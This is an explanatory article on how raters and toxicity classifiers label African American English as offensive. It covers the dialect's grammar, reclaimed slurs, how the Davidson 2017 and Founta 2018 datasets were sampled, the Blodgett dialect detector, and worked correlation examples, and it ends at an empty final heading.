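# Dialect and racial bias in the labelling of African American English as toxic

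## African American English and the making of toxicity labels

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed set of varieties of US English, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. A toxicity label is a tag such as "offensive", "abusive" or "hateful" that a person attaches to a piece of text. Researchers and companies pay raters (the papers call them annotators or crowd workers) to tag thousands of social media posts. They then use the tagged posts to train classifiers, programs that sort new posts without a human reader. In 2019 two research teams reported racial bias in this process. Between them, they found that raters labelled posts in AAE as toxic more often than other posts, and that classifiers repeated the pattern. The explanation lies partly in the dialect and partly in how labelling jobs are run.

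### The dialect

Other names for AAE include African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language and Ebonics. According to the *Survey chapter* on AAE on the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures website, some African Americans speak it as their native variety and others use it as a second one, sometimes only among people they know well. AAE varies somewhat by region. Varieties in southwest Louisiana, for instance, may share patterns with Louisiana Creole. People of all ages speak AAE, but research in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent males, especially in inner cities. The chapter suggests that this may be why the public came to think of AAE as slang.

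African American English (AAE) has a grammar that outsiders get wrong, so "slang" is the wrong word for it. One example is habitual "be". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" because churches in general put their pools there. They reject the same sentence about one particular pool, because its location is permanent and habitual "be" describes something that recurs. Someone who hears "be" as a careless "is" would not expect speakers to treat the two sentences differently.

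AAE speakers can also leave out the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to what follows, so "He in your group?" means "Is he in your group?". This has limits too, since speakers almost always keep the copula in "I'm" and "it's". In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation. For example, "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". A stressed "BIN" puts the start of something far in the past, so "Sue BIN singing" means that Sue started singing long ago and is still singing. Linguists write "BIN" in capitals because the stress gives it this meaning, and readers of a typed post can't hear stress.

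None of this grammar is rude. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) put together a set of AAE posts with no swearing. One begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off" and recommends saving the space for somebody better.

Dialect and race differ, but researchers often have to use one to guess the other. Twitter accounts typically don't record the owner's race, so Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used AAE as a proxy for it in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They added that many African Americans may not use AAE in every context, or at all.

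### Words that outsiders take for insults

Misreadings are easiest to see in vocabulary, as with the word "ass". AAE speakers attach it to adjectives and nouns, as in "ugly-ass junk". *Expressive meaning in an AAE attributive construction* analyses this "-ass" as a piece of grammar similar to "-ish" or "-y" in mainstream English. It conveys the speaker's attitude without changing the facts of the sentence, so "ugly-ass junk" is exactly as ugly as "ugly junk". Linguists call such a word "semantically bleached", meaning that its original sense has faded.

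AAE speakers also use "ass" after a possessive to refer to a person, so "his ass" means "him". The linguist Arthur Spears discussed sentences such as "I'm gonna sue her ass", where "her ass" clearly refers to the woman rather than a part of her body.

In a 1998 chapter, *African-American Language Use: Ideology and So-Called Obscenity*, Spears argued that much of the AAE speech that outsiders call obscene is neutral to its speakers. The words have drifted from their older meanings, and speakers use them in ordinary conversation without causing offence. Spears wrote that in decent weather he could "sit on my front stoop and collect examples". Jones and Hall (2019) quote this remark in *Grammatical Reanalysis and the multiple N-words in African American English* because it matched their own experience. They add that what counts as obscene depends on the language variety, so a listener can misjudge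 speech in one variety by applying the manners of another.

This argument is about vocabulary. A speaker can still use the same words to insult somebody, but the words alone aren't enough to show that a sentence is an insult.

Sap, Card and colleagues took phrases from Spears's chapter and ran them through Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% toxic, while "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, and "Wussup, n\*gga!" scored 90%. AAE speakers understand all four as harmless.

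The two pairs of sentences were meant as an illustration and can't show how often such errors happen in real traffic. The scores are also several years old, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Still, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe the tool as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity.

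### Reclaimed slurs

"N\*gga" needs separate treatment because it has a hostile history. It is a reclaimed slur, which means that members of the group it targeted now use it among themselves without hostile meaning. "Queer" is another example.

Jones and Hall argue that for many AAE speakers the reclaimed form and the old slur ending in "-er" have become two different words. Some of their evidence is phonetic. AAE speakers very often pronounce the "r" when they mean the racial slur, even though they often drop an "r" at the end of an unstressed syllable, which would tend to merge the two forms. The "r" also never appears in new words built on the reclaimed form.

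The meaning has shifted as well, to something close to "guy". Jones and Hall heard a customer in a Harlem barbershop in 2016 say "That white n\*gga alright!", which would make no sense if the word still meant a Black person. They also found people on Twitter complaining that it is disrespectful for a n\*gga to call a girl a bitch. These people were objecting to offensive language, so they evidently didn't consider their own use of n\*gga offensive.

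Outsiders are not as free to use the n-word. Rachel Jeantel, a friend of Trayvon Martin who testified at the trial of the man who shot him, told a television interviewer that the reclaimed form meant a male of any race. She said the form ending in "-er" was racist and that the interviewer had better not say it around Black people. According to a 2017 University of Calgary article on the n-word in hip-hop, Black youth appear to strengthen their solidarity by using it as an in-group term, in direct opposition to its racist use by outsiders.

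The force of the word therefore depends on who says it and to whom. The same spelling can be a greeting between friends or an attack from a hostile stranger. Some Black critics reject the distinction altogether.

Software has often failed to distinguish hateful from harmless uses of a slur. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, reprint sentences from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite that pairs hateful and harmless uses of the same word. In one pair, the speaker uses the n-word to dehumanise the listener in one sentence and to say how much he loves his friends in the other. The four models originally tested on HateCheck correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing.

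That last result is slightly at odds with Perspective's 95% for "his ass", but both can hold because HateCheck tests whether a sentence is hateful, which is a narrower question than whether it is toxic.

### How a labelling job runs

Suppose "I saw his ass yesterday" turns up in a batch of posts for labelling.

African American English got into toxicity datasets because of how their builders sampled posts. Searching for slurs and swearwords also gathers posts whose writers meant no harm. One of the main Twitter datasets began with a list of 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech.

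Small changes in the wording of the question can change the labels, so two teams could show the same posts to the same people and get different results. Sap, Card and colleagues asked raters whether a tweet seemed offensive to them, and separately whether it could seem offensive to anyone. Raters could answer yes, maybe or no, or mark a post as making no sense. They were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them.

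Several paid raters, often three or five, then read and label each post. They usually see only the text, not who wrote it, the earlier messages, or whether the reply was a laugh or a complaint. A rater who speaks AAE may recognise "his ass" as "him", but one who doesn't has to guess the meaning of a sentence whose most conspicuous word is a swearword.

The team now merges the answers. Under majority vote, a post gets the label that most of its raters chose, so if three raters choose "offensive" and two choose "not offensive", the post is labelled offensive. If the team passes on only the merged label, the post looks the same as one that all five raters called offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes* points out that most earlier research worked this way, treating each post as having one correct label that a few raters could supply between them.

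In the last step, training, the classifier receives each text and produces a probability for every possible label. Over thousands of posts, the training procedure compares those probabilities with the merged label and adjusts the classifier's internal weights to make the raters' choice more probable. The classifier therefore learns mistakes that many raters share as if they were correct. If most posts containing "ass" carry the label "offensive", the word will raise the score, and "I saw his ass yesterday" will score high unless enough harmless examples offset the effect.

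### Correlation and false positive rate

Two statistics do most of the work in this research.

Correlation measures how far two things go together. The usual version, Pearson's r, runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Take ten invented posts, five in AAE and five in other English. Raters mark four of the AAE posts offensive and one of the others. For yes-or-no properties like these, r comes from four counts:

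r = (4 × 4 − 1 × 1) / √(5 × 5 × 5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6

The fours are the AAE posts marked offensive and the other posts not marked offensive. The ones are the AAE post not marked offensive and the other post that was. The fives under the root are the totals for AAE posts, other posts, posts marked offensive and posts not marked offensive. If the raters had marked two posts in each group as offensive, r would be 0. In the real studies, dialect is an estimated probability for each post, so r has to be calculated with the general formula, but it is interpreted the same way.

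A correlation of 0.6 does not show why AAE posts were labelled toxic more often. Raters may have misread them, or the sample may have contained ruder posts in AAE than in other English.

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of posts labelled harmless that it marks as toxic. If raters label 100 AAE posts and 100 other posts harmless, and the classifier flags 20 of the AAE posts and 5 of the others, its false positive rate is 20% for AAE posts and 5% for the others.

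The false positive rate depends on the raters' labels, because the raters decide which posts count as harmless. If they had also wrongly labelled 30 more AAE posts offensive, and the classifier flagged all 30, those flags would count as correct and the rate would stay at 20% (20 of 100). Judged by what the writers meant, the classifier would have wrongly flagged 50 of 130 harmless posts, or 38%. So a false positive rate can reveal a gap between dialects and still understate it.

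### The findings in dispute

Three findings carry the case for bias.

*AAE posts receive more toxicity labels.* Sap, Card and colleagues compared raters' labels with the estimated probability that each tweet was in AAE. The Davidson 2017 dataset has about 25,000 tweets, which raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The correlation between the AAE probability and the "offensive" label was 0.42. The Founta 2018 dataset has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none, and the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

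*Offensiveness labels become less common when raters learn the likely dialect.* In an experiment by the same team, raters who saw an estimate of a tweet's dialect, or of its author's race, were significantly less likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend anyone. The tweets had the same wording in every condition, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sabadin and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the problem arises in the labelling.

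Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on the two datasets and found that the classifiers marked AAE tweets as offensive or abusive up to twice as often as others. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in every one. When Sabadin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AAE in 2026, they still relied on these two 2019 papers and *Annotators with Attitudes*.

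## Collecting posts and estimating their dialect

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimate that abusive tweets make up between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets, depending on the type of abuse. A team that labels random tweets therefore spends most of its budget on harmless ones, so the teams that built the main datasets searched for tweets containing slurs and swearwords.

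### The Davidson 2017 dataset

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, began with Hatebase, an online lexicon of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. The lexicon is broad enough to include "charlie" and "bird". They searched Twitter for its terms and found 33,458 users who had posted them. They then downloaded the 85.4 million tweets in those users' timelines and took a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a Hatebase term.

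At least three workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech, and 76% were labelled offensive but not hate speech. The team had told raters to consider context and not to call a tweet hate speech just because it contained a particular word. This warning covered only hate speech, so a rater could follow it and still mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive.

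The team considered African American speech when it chose the labels, citing the everyday use of "n\*gga" by some African Americans as a reason to separate offensive language from hate speech. Many raters labelled such tweets offensive. Critics objected that a word so common among AAE speakers shouldn't count as offensive either. When Davidson and colleagues returned to the dataset in 2019, they agreed that African Americans should not be penalised for using the word, but asked what should happen when a white user directs it at a Black user.

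In their 2019 paper, Davidson and colleagues also acknowledged that AAE is over-represented in the dataset. Some Hatebase terms associated with AAE speakers are more common on Twitter than other terms on the list, so a random sample of the matches contains many of them. The paper compared 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote AAE with 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English, the language that a dialect detector associates with areas of mostly non-Hispanic white residents. "N\*gga" appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the others, or roughly 25,000 and 22,000 tweets. The AAE users wrote only 7% of all these tweets, but more than half the results of a search for the word would come from them.

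Because of over-sampling, all the AAE in the training data contains a Hatebase term, so a classifier has little chance to learn what harmless AAE usually looks like. The over-sampling doesn't make any single label wrong.

### The Founta 2018 dataset

Founta and colleagues relied less on keywords. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in March and April 2017. They removed spam, retweets and tweets that Twitter's software did not recognise as English, then randomly selected about 70,000 of the rest. They added 10,000 "boosted" tweets, each with a strongly negative score from a sentiment program and at least one word from Hatebase or a list of swearwords. The paper describes 80,000 tweets, but the team later released about 100,000. About 35% of the boosted tweets were abusive, while abusive and hateful tweets together made up about 4% of a random sample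 of the same size. Boosted tweets were one-eighth of the dataset described in the paper, but a larger share of its abusive examples, so keywords influenced those examples more than the dataset as a whole.

The language filter may have had the opposite effect, by removing tweets written in AAE. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) found that in 2013 Twitter's software had marked 8.4% of tweets by likely AAE users as non-English, compared with 5.9% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor read 300 tweets that this software or another program had marked as non-English, and only 3 were clearly in another language. If Twitter hadn't fixed the problem by 2017, the random part of the Founta 2018 dataset contains too little AAE.

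The team first tested seven labels with raters: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Raters seldom chose cyberbullying and often confused several of the others, so the team dropped cyberbullying and merged offensive and aggressive into abusive. The trial definition of abusive language included rude language with profanity that can "show intense emotion", which, read literally, could include joyful swearing.

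Five raters judged each tweet. The full pool of raters came from 114 countries, and 48% gave Venezuela as their nationality, compared with 9.8% for the United States. Davidson and colleagues took this to mean that 48% of the workers were in Venezuela, though some may have lived elsewhere. They objected that the team had not considered whether where the workers lived affected the results, or whether the workers knew enough English. The objection is still reasonable, because few of the Venezuelan raters are likely to have grown up around AAE.

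| | Davidson 2017 dataset | Founta 2018 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Timelines of users who had used a Hatebase term | Twitter's public stream, spring 2017 |
| Share chosen by keyword | All | 12.5% of the original 80,000 |
| Raters per tweet | Three or more | Five |
| Labels | Hate speech, offensive, neither | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal |
| Raters | Workers in the United States | Workers of many nationalities, 48% Venezuelan |

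### How the dialect detector works

Neither dataset records which tweets are in AAE. Researchers have mostly estimated this with a dialect detector that Blodgett and colleagues built using the locations people tweet from.

The team started with 16 billion tweets from 2013 and kept those with coordinates in the United States. They wanted casual conversation, so they removed retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets by anyone with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

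Blodgett and colleagues then matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the percentages of its residents who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages over each user's tweets to get four numbers per user. For example, someone who tweets equally often from an area that is 80% Black and one that is 20% Black gets 50% for the Black category. They called the numbers a rough proxy for the likely demographics of the user and the neighbourhood.

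The next step was a mixture model. It contains four language models, one for each census category, and each of these is just a list of words with a probability for every word. The mixture model treats a tweet as a blend of the four. Every word belongs to one category, but nobody knows in advance which. The program gives each word a provisional category and then revisits the words one at a time. The chance of putting word w into category k is proportional to

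(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α × π_uk) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how common the word is in the category. N_wk is the number of times the word is currently assigned to category k, N_k is the total number of words in that category, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The constant β keeps the fraction above zero. The second fraction measures how well the category fits the rest of the tweet and the census data for the user's area. Of the tweet's N_m other words, N_mk are currently assigned to category k, and π_uk is the user's census share for that category. The team set α to 10, which gives the census data as much weight as ten words of the tweet, slightly more than the 9.4 words in the average tweet.

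In an invented example, a user whose areas are 20% Black and 60% white writes a five-word tweet, and four of the words are already in the African American category. For the last word, the second fraction is (4 + 2)/14 for that category and (0 + 6)/14 for the white one. Because these are equal, the choice depends on the word itself. The team found "talmbout" (talking about) to be about 810 times as common in the African American category as outside it, so if that were the last word, it would almost certainly be put in that category too.

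The program makes 300 passes through the words. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words assigned to the African American category, averaged over the last 50 passes.

For a new tweet with no census data, Blodgett and colleagues give the four categories equal starting weights, so the score depends only on the tweet's words. Some tweets get no score because, according to *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022), none of their words are in the model's vocabulary.

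### The 80% threshold

Researchers often count a tweet as AAE if its score is above 0.8. A score of 0.8 means that about 80% of the tweet's words were assigned to the African American category, not that an AAE speaker would recognise the tweet as AAE four times out of five.

To build their AAE corpus, Blodgett and colleagues took every tweet by users who scored at least 80% in the African American category across all their tweets and less than 5% in the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. This gave them 830,000 tweets. Davidson and colleagues also classified users in 2019, but raised the limit for the Hispanic and Asian categories to 10%. Sap and colleagues applied the 80% threshold to single tweets instead.

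The choice between a user-level and a tweet-level cutoff matters most for people who switch dialects. A user with 60 tweets that score 0.95 and 40 that score 0.30 would average 0.69, so a user-level rule would drop all 100 tweets, while a tweet-level rule would keep the 60. A user who averages 0.85 would contribute every tweet under the user-level rule, including any in mainstream English. Davidson and colleagues listed the loss of people who switch dialects as a limitation of their study.

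Classifying single tweets has a different weakness, because a short tweet contains very little evidence of dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) lists some of the tweets that passed the 80% threshold. They include "Smh" (shaking my head), which scored 0.90, and "I did not mean to say dat", which scored 0.96 although "dat" is the only word in it that looks like AAE.

### Testing the detector

Blodgett and colleagues checked whether their high-scoring text had the features that linguists describe in AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the African American category as outside it. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in the AAE corpus as in the white-aligned one. This is good evidence that the detector identifies AAE in large collections of posts.

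The dialect score is weaker evidence about any one tweet. The three grammatical constructions that the team counted became more frequent as scores rose to about 0.7 to 0.8, then less frequent above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a purer sample of AAE.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found a much worse version of the same pattern on web pages. The researchers ran the detector on C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Three native AAE speakers with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics then judged 1,054 of the texts. They found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those scoring 0.9 or more. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names such as Lil Wayne.

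Blodgett and colleagues built the detector for tweets, so these percentages don't apply to the Davidson 2017 and Founta 2018 datasets, but it probably makes the same type of mistake there. For example, a tweet about a rapper can contain words that are common in Black neighbourhoods without being in AAE.

### Swearwords as dialect markers

Davidson and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019 that the dialect detector uses the same words that raters mark as toxic. Blodgett and colleagues list "axx" and "bxtch" among the spellings most strongly tied to the African American category. A tweet containing "bxtch" will tend to get both a higher AAE score and an "offensive" label, so the two would correlate even if raters judged the rest of the dialect correctly.

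The correlation would still be meaningful. If AAE speakers use the word more often and in friendly ways, raters who call it offensive are still penalising them. Comparing tweets that contain the same swearword, or measuring dialect by something other than vocabulary, helps to distinguish this bias from a sample in which the AAE tweets are ruder.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) uses "dialect density", which estimates how much AAE a text contains from features that sociolinguists have documented. This measure misses new expressions that academics haven't studied yet. It can also depend on parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, which have been less accurate on AAE. One parser that Blodgett and colleagues tested recovered 80% of the grammatical relations they checked in white-aligned tweets, but only 64% in AAE tweets.

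Deas and colleagues used a program that looks for 17 AAE constructions, but only to study trends in large collections, and did not trust it with individual texts. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested language models on recognising five grammatical features of AAE. One trained rater wrote the answer key, and no AAE speakers were available to check it. None of these methods is yet a proven replacement for the detector on single tweets.

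### Self-reported race

Researchers can also ask people their race. In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) paid online survey participants $3 each and asked for their race and Twitter handle. They downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets per person, about 5.4 million in total. Sap and colleagues, who later used the data, counted 4,132 participants, of whom 3,184 were white and 374 were African American.

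Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar objected to census matching because census figures go out of date, people tweet away from home, and those who share their location aren't typical of Twitter users. Their surveys avoid these problems, but they include only people who were willing to give their Twitter handle, and white people are over-represented because one of the surveys was open only to them.

Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the detector's AAE score and self-reported African American race, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation (0.21 squared). Some of the mismatch between score and race is not detector error, because a low AAE score is correct when an African American user writes a tweet in mainstream English.

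Combining many of a person's tweets predicts their race better than using a single tweet. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained a model on the detector's scores for single tweets and averaged its predictions for each survey participant. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random African American participant gets a higher score than a random participant from another group. Random guessing gives 0.5, and this model reached 0.802. A model trained directly on the participants' words reached 0.866.

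Self-reported race is better for testing whether Black users have more of their posts flagged, whatever dialect they write in. Swearwords also can't affect how a user's race is recorded, because race isn't inferred from the text. But this measure can't show that AAE is the cause, since Black and white users may also differ in what they tweet about. With 374 African American participants, a few prolific or unusual accounts could also affect the result. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, avoided the cost of surveys by collecting statements of race from Twitter profiles. This method produces far larger datasets, but with more errors.

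### Judgement by AAE speakers

People who speak AAE are the best judges of whether a particular tweet is in AAE. The three speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text had AAE features, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could also spot things the detector can't, such as Hawaiian Creole that resembled AAE and company accounts that imitated AAE to sell products.

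*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asks annotators directly whether a tweet sounds like natural AAE, "something you or someone you know might actually say or write". They can also answer that it is mixed, or too noisy to tell. Before labelling, they state whether they identify as AAE speakers, which region's AAE they know best and how familiar they are with AAE on social media. Asking about region is sensible because a speaker from one city may not recognise another city's slang.

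This method is hard to scale. Deas and colleagues paid $22.50 an hour to have about a thousand texts judged, and warned that three people with this training may not represent AAE speakers in general. The detector is still the practical choice for millions of tweets, and Ghimire used it in 2025. He conceded that testing a toxicity classifier on tweets sorted by another model is a "model-on-model analysis". Having AAE speakers judge a random few hundred of the sorted tweets would at least show how often the sorting was wrong.

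## Testing whether the labels are skewed against the dialect

Once every tweet has an AAE score, researchers can check whether higher-scoring tweets get more toxicity labels. Sap and colleagues did this for the Davidson 2017 and Founta 2018 datasets by correlating each label with the score. The last column below converts their results into the average AAE score of tweets with each label, in standard deviations (a measure of spread) above or below the dataset's average.

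| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE score | Average AAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 | +0.23 |
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 | −0.23 |
| Davidson 2017 | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 | −0.92 |
| Founta 2018 | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 | +0.58 |
| Founta 2018 | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 | +0.62 |
| Founta 2018 | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 | −0.25 |
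| Founta 2018 | None | 53,851 | −0.307 | −0.28 |

The conversion is r × √((1 − p)/p), where r is the correlation and p is the share of tweets with the label. For "offensive", p is 19,190 out of 24,783, or 0.774, so the average is 0.420 × √(0.226/0.774) = 0.23.

### What correlations of this size mean

In a set of 25,000 tweets, even a correlation of 0.02 would rarely arise by chance, so the size of these correlations matters more than their statistical significance.

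The correlations are modest when measured by the share of variation they explain. Squaring 0.42 shows that the AAE score accounts for about 18% of the variation in whether raters called a tweet offensive. For "abusive", it accounts for 13%.

The differences between labels look larger. In the Davidson 2017 dataset, tweets labelled "offensive" scored 1.15 standard deviations higher for AAE than tweets labelled "neither". Sap and colleagues paid new raters to judge a sample from both datasets. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the Davidson 2017 labels and only 0.33 with the Founta 2018 labels. This is a rough comparison, because the new question had different wording and the team balanced the sample by dialect and label. Still, the AAE score correlates with the label "abusive" about as strongly as the new ratings did with the Founta 2018 labels.

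### The near-zero figure for hate speech

The correlation of −0.057 for hate speech is evidence that the AAE tweets were not nastier in every respect. If they had been, raters should have found more hate speech among them. The skew is in the milder label, and one likely reason is that the warning against judging a tweet by a single word applied only to hate speech.

The correlation is less reassuring than it looks, though, because each tweet got only one label. It therefore compares hate speech with all the other tweets in the dataset, 82% of which were labelled "offensive". Tweets labelled hate speech had lower average AAE scores than the offensive ones, but still averaged about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the harmless ones.

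A small correlation can also be misleading when a label is rare. In the Founta 2018 dataset, "hateful" correlates much less with AAE scores than "abusive" does, mainly because raters labelled only 5% of tweets "hateful". Tweets with either label have nearly the same average AAE score.

Sap and colleagues repeated the test on a third dataset, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, and found correlations of 0.168 for "sexism" and −0.117 for "racism". Two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one user wrote 99% of the racist ones, so the correlations may reflect how those three people write more than how raters treat the dialect.

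### Which words carry the correlations

To see which words predicted each label, Sap and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on each dataset. It gives every word a weight for each label, and a large positive weight means the word makes that label more likely. They also ran the dialect detector on each word by itself to find words that both look like AAE and predict a toxicity label.

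In the Founta 2018 dataset, the two words with the most weight for "hateful" were "n\*gga" and "n\*ggas", which the detector strongly associates with AAE. Both words are common, so Sap and colleagues warned that any simple model trained on these labels would call large numbers of tweets hateful just for containing them. In the Davidson 2017 dataset, the words that best predicted "hate speech" were slurs. Some harmless Hatebase terms, including "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", had negative weights.

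The team then checked whether any single word was responsible for a correlation. For each word in the vocabulary, they removed every tweet containing it and recalculated the correlation. Almost all the correlations remained.

Removing tweets with "ass" or "bitch" slightly lowered the correlation for "abusive". Removing tweets with "fucking" raised it most. Raters often labelled those tweets abusive, but the word isn't particularly associated with AAE, so removing them takes out many tweets that were labelled abusive and had low AAE scores.

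"Hateful" was the exception, as its correlation with AAE dropped from 0.141 to 0.047 when tweets containing "n\*gga" or "n\*ggas" were removed. Two forms of one word therefore account for most of the link between AAE and that label. Removing these tweets also raised the correlation for "abusive" from 0.355 to 0.376. This makes sense if raters had labelled many of them hateful, because a hateful tweet counts as "not abusive" and weakens the link between AAE and "abusive". Consistent with this, a classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the same dataset labelled 91% of AAE users' tweets containing "n\*gga" as hateful and 9% as abusive.

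Removing one word at a time can fail to show that a correlation depends on several words together. If four swearwords each produce a quarter of a correlation, removing any one of them leaves three-quarters of it, so the correlation looks robust even though it depends entirely on swearing. Removing all the suspect words at once would be a harder test, but it can't work on the Davidson 2017 dataset, because every tweet there contains a Hatebase term and nothing would be left.

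### Four explanations

A correlation between AAE and toxicity labels could arise in four ways:

- Raters misread the dialect.
- The keyword search picked out harsher posts in AAE than in other English.
- The dialect detector and the raters respond to the same words.
- The posts really do differ in hostility.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. It matters which are, because better raters and a better search fix different problems. Sabadin and colleagues (2026) review the correlations under the heading "Dialect and identity are penalised". The correlations alone don't establish that, although the priming experiment, in which some raters learned a tweet's likely dialect, gives it some support.

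### Raters who misread the dialect

Individual tweets make this explanation plausible. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) cites a tweet from the Davidson 2017 dataset that begins "I ain't never seen a bitch so obsessed with they n\*gga", whose writer then says she is obsessed with hers. Raters labelled the tweet offensive, although it is a cheerful remark about being in love.

*Suum Cuique* (2022) lists similar comments that classifiers or annotators had marked as taboo (offensive, toxic or hateful) but that two African American annotators both judged harmless. One writer needs eye surgery because "i'm blind as a bitch". Another writes "I need to put a bra on but damn I'm lazy". Nothing in the second comment is specific to AAE, so the label was probably a reaction to "damn". People who react to swearwords this way will also mislabel tweets in other dialects.

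*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* gives better evidence of how common the mistake is than hand-picked examples can, because two groups labelled the same sample of 875 tweets for emotion. Three of the annotators were African American AAE speakers and nine did not speak AAE. The AAE speakers marked every emotion more often, except disgust in tweets with many AAE features, which the non-speakers marked more often. The non-speakers' labels were also more closely associated with swearwords and the n-word than the AAE speakers' labels were.

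That supports the idea that outsiders rely too heavily on swearwords. But the AAE speakers marked more anger than the outsiders did, including in the tweets with many AAE features, so the outsiders did not consistently see more hostility. Three people are a small sample of AAE speakers, and disgust is not the same as toxicity.

### Keyword searches and even-handed raters

Offensive labels can correlate with dialect even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a team collects 100 AAE tweets and 100 others by searching for two terms, "bitch" and "yankees". Of the AAE tweets, 80 contain "bitch" and 20 contain "yankees". Of the others, 40 contain "bitch" and 60 contain "yankees". In both dialects, half the tweets with "bitch" are insults, and none of the tweets with "yankees" are. Raters who correctly mark only the insults as offensive will mark 40 of the AAE tweets and 20 of the others.

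| | Offensive | Not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Other English | 20 | 80 | 100 |

r = (40 × 80 − 60 × 20) / √(100 × 100 × 60 × 140) = 2,000/9,165 = 0.22

The raters marked half of the "bitch" tweets as toxic in both AAE (40 of 80) and other English (20 of 40). The correlation between dialect and label comes entirely from the search, which brought in a different mix of tweets for each dialect.

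Now suppose the raters are careless and call every tweet with "bitch" offensive. They mark 80 of the AAE tweets and 40 of the others, and r rises to 0.41, about the size of the real figure for "offensive". They still apply the same rule to everybody, but they wrongly mark 40 of the 60 harmless AAE tweets (67%) and only 20 of the 80 harmless tweets in other English (25%). So a crude rule about swearwords can harm AAE speakers more even if no rater reacts to the dialect.

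The real datasets could easily contain this kind of imbalance. Davidson and colleagues found "b\*tch" in 1.7% of tweets by AAE users and 0.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. The negative weights on "yankees" and "bird" show that some search terms brought in mostly harmless tweets. If those tweets came mainly from users of white-aligned English, the sample would resemble the invented one.

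The Founta 2018 dataset should be less affected by this, because its builders said they chose most of the tweets at random. However, 32% of the released tweets are labelled abusive or hateful, compared with about 4% in the team's early random sample. Either the selection included far more abusive tweets than the description implies, or the raters applied the labels more freely when they labelled the full dataset.

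Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, scores every tweet by the same method, so comparing its results across datasets helps show how much the sample matters. Sap and colleagues ran it in December 2018. Its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson 2017 dataset and 0.45 in the Founta 2018 dataset, but at only 0.056 in 100,000 tweets drawn at random from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. AAE and toxic language are both rarer in ordinary tweets, which by itself lowers the correlation. Even so, a drop this large suggests that the way the teams collected their tweets strongly affected the correlations.

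Comparing only tweets that share a keyword removes much of this effect. Davidson and colleagues did this with their classifiers, using the keywords "n\*gga" and "b\*tch". Most of the gaps between dialects shrank but did not disappear, although differences in other words may explain some of what remained. Researchers could compare the raters' labels in the same way.

### Words that affect both measurements

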